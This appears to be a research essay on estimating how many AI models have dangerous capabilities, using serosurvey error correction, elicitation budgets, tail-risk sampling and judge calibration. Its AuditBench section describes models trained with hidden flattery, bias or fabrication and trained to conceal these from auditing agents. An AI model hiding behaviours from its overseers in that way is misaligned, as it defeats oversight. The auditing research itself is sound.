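A model that refuses every dangerous request but would comply after an hour of retraining has the trait if B includes that hour, and lacks it if B includes no retraining. However, the retrained model counts as a new one, so the team would be testing it and attributing the result to the original. That is defensible when the retraining is light. If a few hundred examples are enough to get correct answers to a wide range of chemistry questions, the original weights must have held most of the chemistry already. But the team should describe the trait as an ability to do the tasks after no more retraining than B allows.

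Another model may fail until it can run code and search the web. Tools belong in B because people who misuse models can connect tools to them. But a tool can also do the task alone, as when a search engine returns complete instructions and the model only copies them out. The tester can check for this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also passes, the test mostly measures the tools.

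A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries is harder to classify. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% for p = 1/10,000 and k = 10,000. How useful this is depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can often tell when an attempt has worked, but someone with 10,000 recipes for a toxin, only one of them correct, gains almost nothing if they can't tell which one it is.

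McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, let models submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt at a task to measure how much feedback on correctness helps. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they told it only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the difference was small (7.5 points against 5.3).

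Even the figures without feedback overstate what a user could achieve, because the main analysis counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, and a user with no answer key would not know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. Testers should therefore state in the budget what feedback the model receives. Where a real user could not check the answers, they should score only the answer that user would end up with.

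Rare success may also reflect frequent refusals more than limited skill. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test in which five small open models with safety training received 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, and an AI judge rated how harmful the answers were.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
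|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the requests, such as how to write a deceptive email asking for bank details, take no special skill to fulfil. Models can fulfil such requests but rarely do. A tester who wants to know what a model can do would learn more by removing the refusals than by waiting for a refusal to fail.

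The last case is a model with unchanged weights that fails in January but passes in June, after somebody publishes a better prompting method. A better antibody test can likewise find an infection that an older one missed. A survey can't define capability by every method anyone might ever invent, because nobody can test for that, even though it is natural to say that the model had the capability all along. If B includes only the methods available on a stated date, the January result is still correct for its budget, and the June result applies to a larger one. To find out whether prevalence had risen between two surveys, the team would have to keep copies of January's models and test them again with June's methods.

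### How prevalence rises with the budget

Suppose that budgets differ only in the number of tokens, and let b(M) be the smallest budget at which model M reaches T on S. Then

prevalence under B = share of models with b(M) ≤ B

This share can't fall as B grows, because the definition takes the best result within the budget. Some models do worse when they work for longer, but a tester with more tokens can always stop early. Budgets that differ in kind can't be ranked this way. Fifty million tokens without tools may reveal either more or less than one million tokens with them.

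AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives an extreme example, a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If T meant completing that attack, prevalence among those models would be zero on any smaller budget, no matter how many of them would have succeeded on a larger one.

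The token budget also affects how long a task a model can complete. For each model, AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured in the time a person would need, that the model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. If the threshold were set at two-hour tasks, that model would meet it only with the larger budget.

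The effect of a larger token budget varies greatly by task. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores there are lower bounds.

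Those experiments covered leading models, and the newer ones usually gained more from large budgets than the older ones. A random sample from Hugging Face would consist mostly of much weaker models, many of which might gain little from extra tokens but could gain a lot from retraining. The budget also matters little for a model far above the threshold. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. B affects the status of models near the threshold, and surveyors can't know in advance how many of those there are.

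A small token budget can also distort trends. AISI estimated that, among models released over the past year, the length of cyber tasks the best models could handle grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Two surveys that both used the smaller budget might therefore miss some of the growth in capability from one survey to the next, even if their methods were identical.

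A survey would do better to report prevalence at several budgets than at one. Suppose that of 1,000 sampled models, 5 pass with ordinary prompts, 20 pass with tools and a large token limit added, and 60 pass with light retraining as well. The prevalence at these three budgets is 0.5%, 2% and 6%. A reader worried about casual users would look at the lowest figure, and one worried about a determined group would look at the highest.

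Money limits how large B can be. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure typically falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A team could use it to set a budget that someone misusing the model might find worth paying.

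### Whether enough retraining makes every model capable

Unlike extra tokens or tools, enough retraining would make almost any large model pass. A developer could take a model that knows no chemistry and make it capable by training it on a library of chemistry textbooks and worked examples. No sharp line separates fine-tuning a model from using its weights as the starting point for building another. If B allowed unlimited retraining, prevalence would approach 100% and reveal almost nothing about the models on the list, because the test would detect capabilities that the retraining itself had added.

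Fixing the budget B makes the definition usable again. If B allows 1,000 training examples and $100 of computing, only some models will reach T. Their share is the proportion of models that somebody with those resources could get to perform the tasks. The limit is partly arbitrary, but so is the cut-off that a laboratory uses to call a blood sample positive.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the limit less arbitrary by distinguishing between eliciting an ability that a model already has and teaching it a new one. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it may both score zero before retraining, and retraining may improve both. They differ in how much they have to absorb from the training examples, which the paper measures in bits.

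The measure relies on the fact that a model gives each possible answer a probability. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so confident correct predictions have a loss near zero and surprises have a high one. Donoway and colleagues record the loss on each new example before the model learns from it. They then subtract the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

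EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, L_final is the finished model's average loss, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose two models start by guessing at four-option questions, for a loss of 2 bits per question. Retraining on 1,000 examples brings both down to 0.2 bits. One gets there after ten examples, so it absorbs about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, averaging 0.9 bits above its final loss, and absorbs about 900 bits. The quick model probably had most of the ability before retraining. A budget of 100 bits would count it as having the latent capability, but not the slow model.

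The result depends on the training method as well as the model, so a survey would have to use the same method throughout. A model that learns nothing also has an EDL near zero, so a low value counts as elicitation only if the model passes the test after training. Because early gains can come from learning the format of the answers, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The team would still have to choose the cut-off, but a limit in bits reflects what the model already held more directly than a limit in dollars, since the same amount of money will buy more training every year.

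### Sampling answers and sampling models

Researchers already have methods for estimating rare dangerous behaviour from small samples, but these estimate the share of one model's answers that are dangerous rather than the share of models capable of something dangerous.

Suppose 100 models each receive the same number of requests, and 1% of all their answers are harmful. One model could be giving harmful answers every time while the others never do, or every model could be giving them 1% of the time. If the threshold T is 50% of requests, prevalence is 1% in the first case and zero in the second. If T is 0.5%, prevalence is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. The overall share of harmful answers can't distinguish between the two cases.

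Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users then send it billions. Each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability is tiny for most requests, but the highest one is likely to rise as the number of requests grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way.

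To use the pattern, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test sample to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to predict the worst case in a much larger set. For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and they assume it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. This predicts a probability of about 1 in 460 for 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

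Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions concerning 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of their worst-case forecasts were that close. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

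Most of these experiments tracked the probability of a single harmful statement, which is quick to compute, instead of the probability of any useful answer. A smaller experiment counted all answers that contained a key term, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

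Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for each request, and estimating a very small one by repeating the same question takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

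The tester makes the altered version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the average difference while it generates an answer. This pushes the model towards unsafe answers without retraining it. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x and p(x) is the probability that the original does, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

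where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives one half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers at all.

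The altered model must stay close enough to the original for the correction to work. If it produces harmful answers that the original would almost never give, most samples contribute almost nothing and the estimate becomes erratic. The method therefore searches for a suitable strength of alteration, and can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. On tests of harmful, flattering and made-up answers, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

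In the same experiments, the probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a request was worded. For Qwen2.5-7B, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised that probability from 0.02% to 45%. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to defeat the safeguards. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will respond to users who phrase the question differently. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the AI judge makes carry over into the estimates.

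Neither method yields a count of capable models, because even a million answers from one model are a sample of one model. Both could still be useful as part of the test in a survey. With importance sampling, a team might use 500 or 1,000 attempts to estimate what 10,000 would produce. But it would have to build and tune an altered version of every model it sampled, which it could not do for closed models without the companies' help. To count capable models, it would also need a threshold for turning each estimated probability into a yes or a no.

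## Correcting the count for a test that makes mistakes

Even after a survey team has defined a dangerous capability, its test for that capability will sometimes be wrong. The test may miss a capable model that needed a better prompt, or flag an incapable one because the grader accepted a confident but wrong answer. Antibody tests also make both kinds of mistake, and the third premise of a serosurvey is that the surveyor knows how often each kind happens. The surveyor can then use simple algebra to calculate the share of people infected from the share of tests that are positive.

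### From the share flagged to the share capable

A test's sensitivity (Se) is the share of capable models that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of incapable models that it clears. Let π be the true prevalence, and let p now be the apparent prevalence, the share of the sample that the test flags.

Some of the flagged models really are capable. They make up a share Se × π of the sample, because a share π of all models are capable and the test flags a share Se of those. The other flagged models are false positives. A share 1 − π of all models are incapable, and the test wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two groups gives

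p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π turns this into

p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. The test would flag a share 1 − Sp of the models by mistake if none were capable, and a share Se if all were. The estimate is the distance from 1 − Sp to p, as a fraction of the distance from 1 − Sp to Se.

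The correction can be large when the trait is rare. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the textbook example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test should correctly flag 9.5 of the 10 who are sick and wrongly flag 49.5 of the 990 who are healthy. The apparent prevalence is therefore 5.9%, almost six times the true prevalence, and only 16% of the people who test positive are sick. The formula corrects this to the true prevalence of 1%, since (0.059 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.01.

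The raw share can also be too low, because missed cases outnumber false positives when enough units have the trait. The two errors cancel when the true prevalence is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is about 7% for a test with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. The raw share overstates prevalence below that point and understates it above.

### Twenty flagged models in a sample of 400

Suppose a team draws 400 deployed models at random and its test flags 20 of them, an apparent prevalence of 5%. The corrected estimate depends on how accurate the test is.

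| Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected false positives | Estimated prevalence | Capable models in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 12 | 0.02/0.57 = 3.5% | 14 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 20 | 0/0.55 = 0% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.04/0.19 = 21% | 84 |

The raw figure of 5% is wrong in all three cases. Lowering the specificity by two percentage points reduces the estimate from 3.5% to zero, because a test that wrongly flags 5% of incapable models would flag 20 out of 400 even if none were capable. In the last row, nearly all the flags are correct, but the test misses four capable models for every one it catches.

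The formula can also give impossible answers. If the test in the first row had flagged only 10 models, the estimate would be (0.025 − 0.03)/0.57, or about −0.9%. A negative estimate means the test flagged fewer models than its false-positive rate alone would predict, either by chance or because the specificity is higher than the team thought. Analysts usually report such a result as zero.

Even a correct estimate of the share doesn't show which flagged models are capable. About 8 of the 20 would be capable with the first row's figures, and about 17 with the last row's.

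### Why a weak test gives an unstable answer

The denominator of the formula, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the rate at which the test flags capable models minus the rate at which it flags incapable ones. If a test flags 30% of both groups, it will flag 30% of any sample, whatever the true prevalence. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate prevalence, and the formula divides by zero.

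When J is small but not zero, the formula works but magnifies every error. In a sample of 400 with 20 flagged, the standard error of the apparent prevalence is about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by J raises this to 1.9 points for the test in the first row of the table and 5.7 points for the one in the last.

Those figures treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. In practice a team estimates them by running the test on reference models, whose true status it has already established. If it has m₁ capable reference models and m₀ incapable ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

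[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of models in the survey. The three terms in the numerator come from the limited size of the survey, the uncertainty about specificity and the uncertainty about sensitivity.

If the team measured the first row's error rates on 100 incapable and 20 capable reference models, the standard error is 3.5 points, as large as the estimate. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for two thirds of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for only 4%, because π² is tiny when the trait is rare. Testing 1,000 incapable reference models instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, whereas surveying 40,000 models instead of 400 would reduce it only to 3.0.

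In the last row, by contrast, the estimated prevalence is 21%, with a standard error of 12 points, and uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for about two thirds of the variance. A team can't decide which kind of reference model to collect until it has at least a rough idea of how common the capability is and how much its test misses.

### The Santa Clara survey

The Santa Clara survey that recruited people through Facebook became the best-known example of what can go wrong. For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 residents at three drive-through sites on 3 and 4 April 2020. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive.

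Women and white residents were overrepresented in the sample, so the researchers weighted it to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postal district, which raised the estimated prevalence to 2.81%. They then calculated three alternative corrections for the test's errors, one using the manufacturer's figures, one using their own smaller set of checks at Stanford, and one using both.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence (95% interval) |
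|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 91.8% | 99.5% | 2.49% (1.80 to 3.17%) |
| Stanford | 67.6% | 100% | 4.16% (2.58 to 5.70%) |
| Both combined | 80.3% | 99.5% | 2.75% (2.01 to 3.49%) |

Bendavid and colleagues concluded from the lowest and highest estimates that between 48,000 and 81,000 residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 for each of the county's 956 confirmed cases. Dividing a projected 100 deaths by the number of infections gave a risk of death of 0.12 to 0.2%. Estimates from places with large outbreaks had been between 0.5 and 1%, so the survey implied that the virus was much less deadly.

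The conclusion depended on the test's specificity. If the test wrongly flagged 1.5% of uninfected people, it would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people with no infections. The evidence against such a high error rate was that 399 of 401 blood samples known to be free of the antibodies had tested negative. Six false positives instead of two would have lowered the measured specificity to 98.5%. The Bendavid team's 95% interval for specificity ran from 98.3 to 99.9%, so it included 98.5%, at which every positive in the survey could have been false.

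All three intervals for prevalence still excluded zero, partly because of the weighting, which the researchers applied before correcting for errors. The weighting nearly doubled the raw figure because many positives came from groups with few participants, each of whom received a large weight. Gelman and Carpenter considered these weights noisy and also criticised the lack of adjustment for age. They added that the researchers misapplied the approximation they used to combine the uncertainties, which is unreliable in any case when a share is close to 0 or 1.

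Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the unweighted counts with Bayesian statistics. This approach starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data better. It never gives a negative prevalence, and its estimate includes the uncertainty about the test. Using the 401 samples for specificity and 122 for sensitivity, they got a 95% interval for prevalence of 0 to 1.8%.

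Bendavid and colleagues soon issued a revised version with far more reference data. Of 3,324 samples without antibodies, 3,308 had tested negative. The specificity was again 99.5%, and the additional data seemed to make that estimate precise. But the samples came from 13 studies whose results differed. Gelman's *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), a blog post that preceded the paper, lists the counts for each study. One study had no false positives in 1,102 samples, and another had 4 in 150. The first study's rate would have produced no false positives in Santa Clara, while the second's would have produced about 89, more than all the positives the survey found.

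Adding up the 13 studies hides this variation. Gelman and Carpenter instead let the error rates differ between studies and estimated how much they differed. With weak assumptions about the size of the differences, the interval for prevalence widened to 0–16%. The upper end is far above the 1.5% who tested positive because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out a test that missed almost every infection. When they assumed that sensitivity varies only modestly between laboratories, the interval narrowed to 0.1–2.1%.

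Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data could not show whether the original claim was true, because 50 positives were too few given the doubt about specificity. They did not conclude that the claim was false or that the county had no infections. The narrower interval depends partly on their judgment about how much laboratories differ. They argue that any method needs some such assumption, and that the original team made a stronger one by treating the error rates as identical everywhere.

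The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), drew on 18 assessments of the test. It estimates prevalence at 1.2% without weighting (0.7 to 1.8%) and 2.8% with weighting (1.3 to 4.2%), and concludes only that infection was likely more widespread than the case count indicated. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in 0.26% of 387 hospital patients and 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors in the San Francisco Bay Area in the same month. Neither group represents Santa Clara County, but both results fit a low prevalence better than a high one.

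The individual results were even less certain than the total. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* calculates that the chance that a participant with a positive test had been infected could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Correcting AI judges

AI researchers already use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, though on answers rather than models. Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are correct. The share of answers the judge accepts is the apparent prevalence, and the share that are actually correct is the true prevalence.

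*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) proposes measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a set of answers that people have also graded, and then applying the formula. In its example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The raw score from this judge is too high for any model that is right less than 75% of the time, and too low for any model that does better.

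Lee and colleagues ran simulations with that judge, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones. The usual 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the true share of wins in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

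A small number of careful human grades can give a better estimate than an automatic judge's corrected grades. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is better, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the best came close. The requirement is much stricter for rare traits. By their formula, if 3.5% of units have the trait, a test with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 97% for both to beat spending the same human effort on direct checks. Researchers surveying models with a mediocre automatic test might therefore learn more by examining fewer models thoroughly.

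Other corrections give narrower intervals. In prediction-powered inference, people grade a random subset of the answers that the judge grades. The analyst then subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from its score on the full set, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, a tuned version gave intervals about a tenth as wide when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

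The difference was also large on real votes. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using two AI judges and human votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the share of wins were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. The tuned alternatives gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Dividing by J widens the intervals most when the judges are weak and there are few human votes. Here J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and each correction relied on fewer than 50 human votes.

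Prediction-powered inference is at a disadvantage for rare traits because it requires the human-graded subset to have, on average, the same share of correct answers as the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the shares differ, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. If 3.5% of models are capable, a random subset of 40 would contain only one or two capable ones. A team using the Rogan–Gladen estimator could instead seek out capable reference models from any source.

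But the error rates may not be the same in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when analysts use one set of error rates for two models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One of the judges, Mistral Large, could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

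The judge's raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, although Gemma was actually ahead. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Measuring the error rates separately for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. The problem was smaller on mathematics questions, but the shared correction still found a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

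Fiedler shows that the bias from borrowed error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. In the survey of 400 models, if the true specificity were one percentage point lower than the team believes, the 3.5% estimate would be about 1.7 points too high, or roughly double the true figure. A margin of error based on the size of the reference set would not reveal the mistake. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, and weakening the claim if J is low or varies.

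### When the test flags nothing

The correction fails completely when the test returns no positives. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it counted as a failure. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items wrongly added to an order.

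With p = 0, the formula becomes

π = (Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

If J is positive, the corrected estimate is zero when the specificity is perfect and negative when it is lower. No choice of error rates can then make it positive, so the correction could not recover any of the defects that people had found.

The gate missed these defects mainly because nobody had connected the judge's scores to it. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. When Zhang and colleagues looked at the judge's written notes on 220 conversations, they found suspected bugs in 125. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, 113 were under "brand voice", because the scoring form had no category for such problems. The gate's sensitivity to these defects was therefore close to zero, regardless of how good the judge was.

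Zhang and colleagues say that when a gate flags nothing, nobody can put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the gate's sensitivity is unknown. If human checks had shown that the gate catches, say, a fifth of defective conversations, a run of zeros would still put an upper limit on how common defects are. The zero is uninformative here because the gate had almost no chance of flagging anything. A capability test that relies on asking dangerous questions directly could fail in the same way, flagging no models because they all refuse.

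In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the gate reports defects in 10% of conversations. If it catches about a fifth of the real defects, the true rate would be between 29 and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on the specificity, which nobody had measured. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because their sensitivity figure is based on recurring kinds of problem rather than conversations. Their test conversations also contained more of the difficult situations that the gate handles worst, so the gap between the reported and true rates would probably be smaller for ordinary customers' orders.

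### From grading answers to classifying models

The algebra doesn't depend on what the team is counting, so a survey of models can use the same formulas for the estimate and its variance, with models in place of answers. Its reference set can have a much higher share of capable models than the population has, provided that the test makes mistakes at the same rates in both.

The team has to measure sensitivity and specificity for the whole test, counting models rather than answers, because the test combines many judged answers into one verdict and its error rates differ from the judge's. Suppose an incapable model gets all 50 questions wrong and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers. If one accepted answer is enough to flag the model, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If ten are required, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. Both figures assume that the judge's mistakes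 are independent. If the judge always accepts wrong answers written in a certain confident style, it could accept many from one model, and requiring ten would then prevent fewer false positives than the calculation suggests.

A survey of models also has much less data to work with. A judge can grade millions of answers, so its only important source of uncertainty is the reference set. A survey that tests a few hundred models in depth has a large sampling error as well, and probably few reference models.

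False positives should be easier to deal with than they were in Santa Clara, because specialists can check whether each flagged model's answers are right. If they confirmed 8 of the 20 flagged models, the specificity of the whole procedure would be close to 1, which would largely remove the doubt that undermined the Santa Clara result. The estimate would then be the confirmed share (2%) divided by the sensitivity (0.60), or 3.3%.

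The test would still miss some models, and the survey's results don't show how many. If the sensitivity were 0.20 instead of 0.60, the same eight confirmed models would imply a prevalence of 10%. Human graders can usually tell whether an answer is correct, though they miss things too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one flagged 15, the other flagged 9, and they agreed on only 8. Establishing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than grading an answer, because a better method might still draw the capability out.

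The error rates may also differ between the reference models and the rest. Bendavid and colleagues warned of this for antibody tests, since people with mild infections may produce fewer antibodies and a test that works on hospital patients may miss them. Similarly, capable reference models are probably easier to test than an obscure model whose ability nobody has seen, because somebody has already got them to show the capability. If a test catches 90% of the capable reference models but only 30% of the capable models in the population, the corrected estimate will be about a third of the true prevalence, even with no false positives.

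## Measuring how many capable models a test misses

Laboratories measure an antibody test's error rates on blood whose status they already know. Blood from patients with a confirmed infection shows how often the test misses antibodies. Blood stored from before the epidemic shows how often the test gives a false positive, because nobody could have had antibodies to a virus that wasn't yet circulating. The people who gave these samples differ from the people in the survey mainly in whether they have been infected.

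Suitable reference models are harder to obtain. Models already known to be capable are probably the easiest to detect, so researchers who want reference models that hide an ability have to build them.

No model is certain to lack a dangerous capability, and the nearest equivalent to stored blood is an old model. A small language model from 2019 almost certainly can't guide anyone through making a chemical weapon. But it differs from a current model in nearly every respect, so a test that correctly clears the old model might still wrongly flag a current one that gives fluent, confident and incorrect answers.

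Researchers could build a known positive by training a capable model to conceal its ability, or by training an ability into a model that lacks it. The first method may damage the ability as well as hide it. The second adds the ability in one recent round of training, which may leave traces that an ability gained in ordinary training would not. Few laboratories would want to create a dangerous model just to check a test, so they might plant a harmless skill instead. Two existing sets of reference models show what this work involves, though they contain hidden behaviours rather than dangerous capabilities.

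### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some invent sources when asked about AI safety. These behaviours are tendencies, since any version of Llama can flatter people and the auditor has to find out which ones habitually do. The auditor's success rates therefore don't apply to dangerous capabilities, but they show how much measured sensitivity can depend on how researchers make their positives.

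To plant each behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. A milder method used only examples of answers that did not disclose the behaviour, and a stronger one also used answers that disclosed it, as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

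An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text, outside the usual chat format, and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. One of them, meant to make models more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

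How the team trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

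A difference that large would matter in a survey. Suppose specialists confirm that 8 of 400 sampled models, or 2%, are capable. Dividing by a sensitivity of 51.3% gives a prevalence of 3.9%, and dividing by 22.2% gives 9.0%. The two estimates differ only because of the choice of reference models.

AuditBench also measures only a kind of sensitivity, and a survey needs specificity too. Every model the agent investigated had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions told it to find one, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly report a behaviour in a model that had none. A survey team would have to decide whether a model has anything to find, which is a different task from guessing what it is.

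Even known positives can be flawed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data made many of the models with stronger concealment write the user's next message as well as their own. A detector could learn to recognise such a side effect instead of the behaviour. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

The opposite problem is a planted behaviour that the model barely shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used some of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen 3 14B instead of Llama. They first checked how clearly each model showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen, and kept seven. A team that skips this step and counts weak examples as positives will overestimate how often its test misses planted behaviours.

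### TrojAI

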